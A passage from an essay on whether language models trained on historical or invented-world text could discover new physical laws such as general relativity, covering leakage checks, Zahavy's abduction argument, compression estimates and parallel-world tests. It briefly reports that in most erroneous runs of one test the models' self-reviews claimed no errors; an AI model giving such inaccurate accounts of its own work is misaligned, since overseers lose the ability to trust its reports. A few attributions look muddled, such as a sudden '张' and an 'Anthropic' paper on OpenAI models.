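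In *A Language Model from 1913* (June 2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe a third model, whose training text ends just before general relativity. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They mention the Einstein test as a use that requires a model free of later knowledge, and they put much of their effort into checking whether theirs was.

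### How much of the future got in

One check measures the model's surprise at a description of a historical event. Researchers calculate how many bits the model needs to encode the text, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigns, and divide by the text's length in bytes. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte.

Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events. Talkie's surprise was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and saw a similar rise around the cutoff of each historical model they plotted, while a modern model's surprise stayed about the same throughout. These results show that the cutoffs are real, but an average over hundreds of events would hardly change if a few dozen modern pages had got into the training data.

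Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models what each event was and when it happened. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is evidence of leakage. This table gives the share of events about which each model could add something correct, even if it got the year wrong. It also gives scores on two sets of school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. The science tests came before the models were trained in conversation, and the event questions came after. GPT-1900 is Hla's model, and Qwen3-4B is a small modern one.

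| Model | Text up to | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Science, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% / 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% / 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% / 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | – | – | 77.4% / 51.6% |

The low figures for later events may understate how much leaked into the training text, because a model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of what leaked. TypewriterLM's answers showed some knowledge of 20.3 per cent of the earlier events and 0.6 per cent of the later ones. If it retains leaked events equally well, then about 0.6/20.3, or 3 per cent, of the later events were in its training text. The real share could be lower if some answers were lucky guesses, or higher if leaked events appear on fewer pages than earlier ones.

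Some of the leaks were easy to trace. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because library catalogues sometimes date every volume of a series by the year the series began. A 1919 article on relativity could get in the same way if its journal began in 1869 and the catalogue gave the article that date. One such article might be enough to spoil the result of the Einstein test.

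Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also leak later knowledge into it. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla's model learned this from answers that a modern language model had written freely, so even its remark about pulses of light may draw on twentieth-century knowledge. For their own model, they accepted an answer only if all its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a passage printed before the cutoff.

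### Why failure shows little so far

Successes are hard to trust because of leakage. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the models are weak in general. Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. A model that can't do school science won't discover relativity, whatever kind of inference that takes, so its failure isn't evidence about the kind of inference required.

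The texts are also a poor record of the physics. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus, though the library books that make up most of the rest include some science. Both TypewriterLM and Talkie learned mainly from English texts, while Einstein and Riemann wrote in German. Einstein also needed the mathematics of tensors, which two Italians had set out in French. Levine and colleagues attribute some of Talkie's weakness to poor scanning, which probably damages equations more than prose.

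Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0.

As a control for Talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and training compute, but on text from today's web. The twin did better on average, though leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Nobody seems to have used such a pair for the Einstein test. If the twin has read accounts of relativity and still can't follow the argument when prompted with the evidence, we should attribute the older model's failure to its size and training rather than to the limits of old texts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as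 capable as the original ChatGPT.

### The jump that Zahavy thinks is missing

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack something that more text of this kind wouldn't supply. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which we can illustrate with an Alienese harbour:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. The water is high whenever the moon is overhead, and the moon will be overhead at nine, so the water will be high at nine.
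- Induction gets the rule from many cases, such as 500 nights on which the clerk recorded both the moon and the water.
- Abduction invents an explanation for a surprise. One night the water is high with no moon overhead, and somebody suggests that there is a second, dark moon.

Zahavy's argument about general relativity then goes as follows:

1. Before Einstein, Newton's law of gravitation had almost no errors to explain. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.
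2. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost nothing pushing it towards a new theory.
3. Deduction couldn't have supplied the theory's basic assumptions, because deduction has to start from assumptions.
4. Einstein found them by imagining physical situations, such as a man falling from a roof who feels no gravity. This kind of abduction draws on bodily experience, which language models don't have.

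Zahavy concludes that language models can't make the jump, but that systems able to act in a realistic simulated world might. *LLMs can't jump* concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and Marcel Grossmann for two years. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations but abandoned them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Since a library from 1911 already contains the insight about falling observers, a model might pass Hassabis's test mostly by derivation, which Zahavy thinks it can do.

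The appeal to bodily experience is the least convincing part of the argument. A hat dropped in a falling lift hovers, because all bodies fall with the same acceleration g and the hat's acceleration relative to the lift is therefore g − g = 0. This follows from physics that was already centuries old, and working it out requires no memory of falling. Einstein went further by treating the hovering as a clue to what gravity is. He reported that words seemed to play no part in such thinking, but his account of how he found the idea doesn't show that a learner couldn't find it another way.

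Physicists have also found laws by removing a contradiction. Ampère's law of magnetism conflicted with the conservation of electric charge. James Clerk Maxwell added a term that removed the conflict, and the new equations predicted radio waves. Maxwell first arrived at the term by imagining space full of spinning cells, which fits Zahavy's picture, but anyone could have noticed the contradiction in the equations.

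### What Mercury's orbit was worth in bits

Zahavy opposes the view that discovery is a form of compression. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2008 that scientists look for ever shorter descriptions of what they observe. On this view, a learner should prefer general relativity to Newton's law if it takes fewer bits to write down the theory and the observations encoded with it than to do the same with Newton's law. We can estimate how that comparison would have gone in 1911.

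General relativity makes an orbit turn by an extra

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²))

radians per revolution, where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which gives the observed 43 arcseconds.

In the same century the planet travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun, so Newton's law was wrong by only 8 parts in 100 million. A program that adjusts itself to reduce its average error would hardly notice, just as Zahavy says. But suppose astronomers had measured the shift with a typical error of 2 arcseconds. Newton's prediction was then 21.5 times that error away from the observation. If the errors follow a bell curve, encoding the observation with Newton's law takes

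21.5² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 333

more bits than encoding it with a theory that gets the shift right. So there was an error signal, at least for a learner that compares whole theories, as Solomonoff's does.

However, a shorter repair to Newton's law was available. The law says that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's orbit. Specifying eight decimal places takes about 27 bits, or little more than three typed characters. A program for general relativity is almost certainly more than three characters longer than one for Newton's law, so with only Mercury to explain, compression favours Hall's change over general relativity. *LLMs can’t jump* also warns that a program driven by compression might patch Newton's law instead of replacing it.

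Other texts could have shown that Hall's law was wrong. Under that law, every orbit turns by the same 0.104 arcseconds per revolution. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times in a century, so its orbit should have turned by an extra 138 arcseconds. By 1911 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out. An unseen planet or a cloud of dust near the Sun was harder to exclude, because its supporters could adjust its mass and position. Each adjustable number also takes bits to specify, but the total is perhaps still smaller than for general relativity.

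Besides the evidence from the planets, the library contained two theories that contradict each other. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A learner that keeps both theories needs extra rules about when to use each, which a single theory would make unnecessary. Zahavy agrees that a modern AI could plausibly spot contradictions of this kind. *LLMs can't jump* replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, since Einstein tried longer, incorrect equations before he reached it.

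A good objection to compression as a way of searching for theories is that a preference for short descriptions can only rank theories that somebody has already written down. Current models have trouble with both finding and ranking them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports tests of fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which had to find formulas that explained new observations better than the published ones. The models could reproduce known laws from memory but struggled to discover new structure, and they didn't consistently choose the best of their own formulas.

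### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy also cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues, published in 2025. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law until it predicted the planets' future positions very well. Then they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and used another program to search for a formula that matched its answers. If the model had found Newton's law, the formula should have been the same for every planetary system. But 张 reports that the model produced different, incorrect laws for different systems.

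A learner can predict a planet's next position by continuing its ellipse, without a law of gravity, just as the Babylonians predicted eclipses without one. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the discovery of a law. It is weaker evidence about what language models can do, since this model was trained only on positions, not on physics texts. Forces may also have been the wrong thing to test for, as the colours of the discs were with the Othello model. But a model that had learned one general law in some other form would probably not have produced such inconsistent results.

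A theory can even predict perfectly and have no content. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a summary that replaces every state of a system with zero. A standard test of such summaries is whether one can predict the summary's future from its present. This summary is always zero, so it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed every time when the test also required recovering chosen measurements of the original system from the summary.

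For this reason, some newer tests score prediction and explanation separately. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), for example, a model investigates particles in an invented world. One score measures how well the model's law predicts the paths of new particles, and another measures whether the model has identified the features of the world that explain those paths.

### Physics that nobody has written about

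Researchers invent new worlds because a modern model has already read about ours. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a small test of how much this matters. A model with 20 billion parameters chose between two answers about each of five episodes. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the descriptions contained the usual names and 48 per cent when the researchers removed them (guessing would score 50). With 60 trials, a drop this large is unlikely to be luck. But the test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, and the researchers don't claim that the result generalises.

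Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested stronger models in three unfamiliar worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four different areas. Each run had four stages:

1. The model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in the world and proposed rules to explain them.
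2. It restated its rules precisely enough for somebody else to apply them.
3. It used them to predict quantities in new situations.
4. It reviewed its own work for mistakes.

Each stage was a fresh session in which the model saw only what it had written earlier. To pass, a run had to succeed at the first three stages. Across Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6 of 15 runs passed in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. Zhang marked the first two worlds on an additional criterion, so the standard for passing was lowest in Decay World.

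In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. The same mistake is easy to make in the F = mv world. A cart there moves at speed F/m while somebody pushes it, so in time t it covers a distance of Ft/m. In our world, without friction, a cart starting from rest covers Ft²/2m. Pushing for twice as long takes the cart twice as far in the F = mv world and four times as far in ours, so a model that used our law would still correctly answer that the cart goes farther, but would get the distance wrong.

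In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained such an error, the model's review reported no errors.

A program trained only on Alienese would not know earthly physics, but it could still revert to the aliens' own. If the aliens believed something like Aristotle's physics, they would take it for granted in nearly every text about motion. To find laws they did not know, the program would have to go against most of what it had read, as these models had to.

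### Proofs and facts about the world

AI has had far more success in mathematics. Zhang recounts that in May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model constructed a counterexample. AI settled several more famous problems later that year. According to Zhang, Mullainathan called the May result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions, although it also relied on ideas already in the literature.

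These results show that a program trained largely on human writing can find truths that no human had written down. They also support Zahavy's concession that a model could derive general relativity from the right assumptions, since much of that work is mathematics. They don't show that a model could find out which assumptions are true of a world it can't observe.

A theorem follows from its axioms in every possible world, so text-equivalent worlds can't differ in how many points can be one unit apart, though they may differ in the craters on a distant moon. A learner with unlimited computing power could find any provable theorem by searching through all possible proofs, and would need the corpus only to learn what the question was. But logic doesn't require gravity to weaken with the square of the distance. If the texts are consistent with both a power of 2 and a power of 2.00000016, the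 learner can't determine which is correct by reasoning.

Mathematics also has a better way to check answers. A program can reject a faulty proof within seconds, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works. The learner has no such program for a proposed law of the source world and can only compare the law with more text.

Theoretical physics is a mixed case. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula in particle physics, which another OpenAI model then proved. Physicists had long assumed that certain interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, have a strength of zero at the simplest level of calculation. The formula shows that under special conditions the strength is not zero. This was a surprising consequence of the accepted theory, and finding it took no new observation. Whether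 nature behaves that way depends on whether the theory is true, which physicists established by experiment.

If the aliens had written down correct laws without working out all the consequences, a program as good at mathematics as today's best could probably work out a great deal about their world that they did not know. If the laws were missing from the texts, the program would have to find them first, and its mathematical skill would help only with working out their consequences.

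### What an experiment adds

Suppose the corpus contains the records of Alienese hauliers, who pull carts with something like oxen. Twice as many animals pull a cart twice as fast, so the records fit a law that speed is proportional to force. They also fit Newton's laws with friction. If friction equals k times the speed v, the cart obeys

m × (rate of change of v) = F − kv,

and it soon settles at v = F/k. The difference appears only when the animals stop pulling. Under Newton's laws, the cart keeps rolling for a time of roughly m/k, which for a cart of 400 kilograms and a k of 800 kilograms per second is half a second. If no haulier thought that worth recording, a million more pages of haulage records would not help. One push of a sledge on smooth ice would settle the question.

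An experimenter can choose an observation that separates two theories, but a reader can use it only if somebody has already made it. For general relativity, one such observation was the bending of starlight that passes the Sun, measured during an eclipse. The theory predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 4GM/Rc², where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, or 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half that. With a typical error of 0.2 arcseconds, one good measurement would favour the right figure by about 14 bits. It would also count against the rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, since a cloud of dust heavy enough to shift a planet would hardly bend starlight. The library of 1911 couldn't contain this measurement, because nobody had yet made it. A fairer version of Hassabis's test might let the model request any measurement that was possible at the time.

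Being able to experiment is not enough, though. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which models explored simulated worlds with altered laws. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered laws correctly and support them with evidence from the model's own exploration. GPT-6 Astra did this 16.7 per cent of the time, and none of the other models listed did it at all. Claude Opus 5 stated the laws correctly 16.7 per cent of the time, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0 per cent, but never with adequate evidence. GPT-6 Astra almost always had evidence for what it reported, but it usually did not report the complete law.

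Researchers could also build a test much closer to the astronomers' situation. They could simulate a world with an invented law and fill it with writers who don't know the law but record its effects in logs, accounts and letters. A model trained from scratch on these texts could not have read about the law, and the researchers could make the corpus as large as they liked. By adding one kind of text at a time, they could find out which records make a law discoverable. The simulated writers would have to leave out what real writers leave out, which may be the hardest part to get right.

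If the texts suggested an unknown law of heat or magnetism, the astronomers could test it in a laboratory at home, provided the same physics holds on both planets. They couldn't do this with other hidden facts. To find a lost Alienese city, for example, somebody would have to dig on the other planet.
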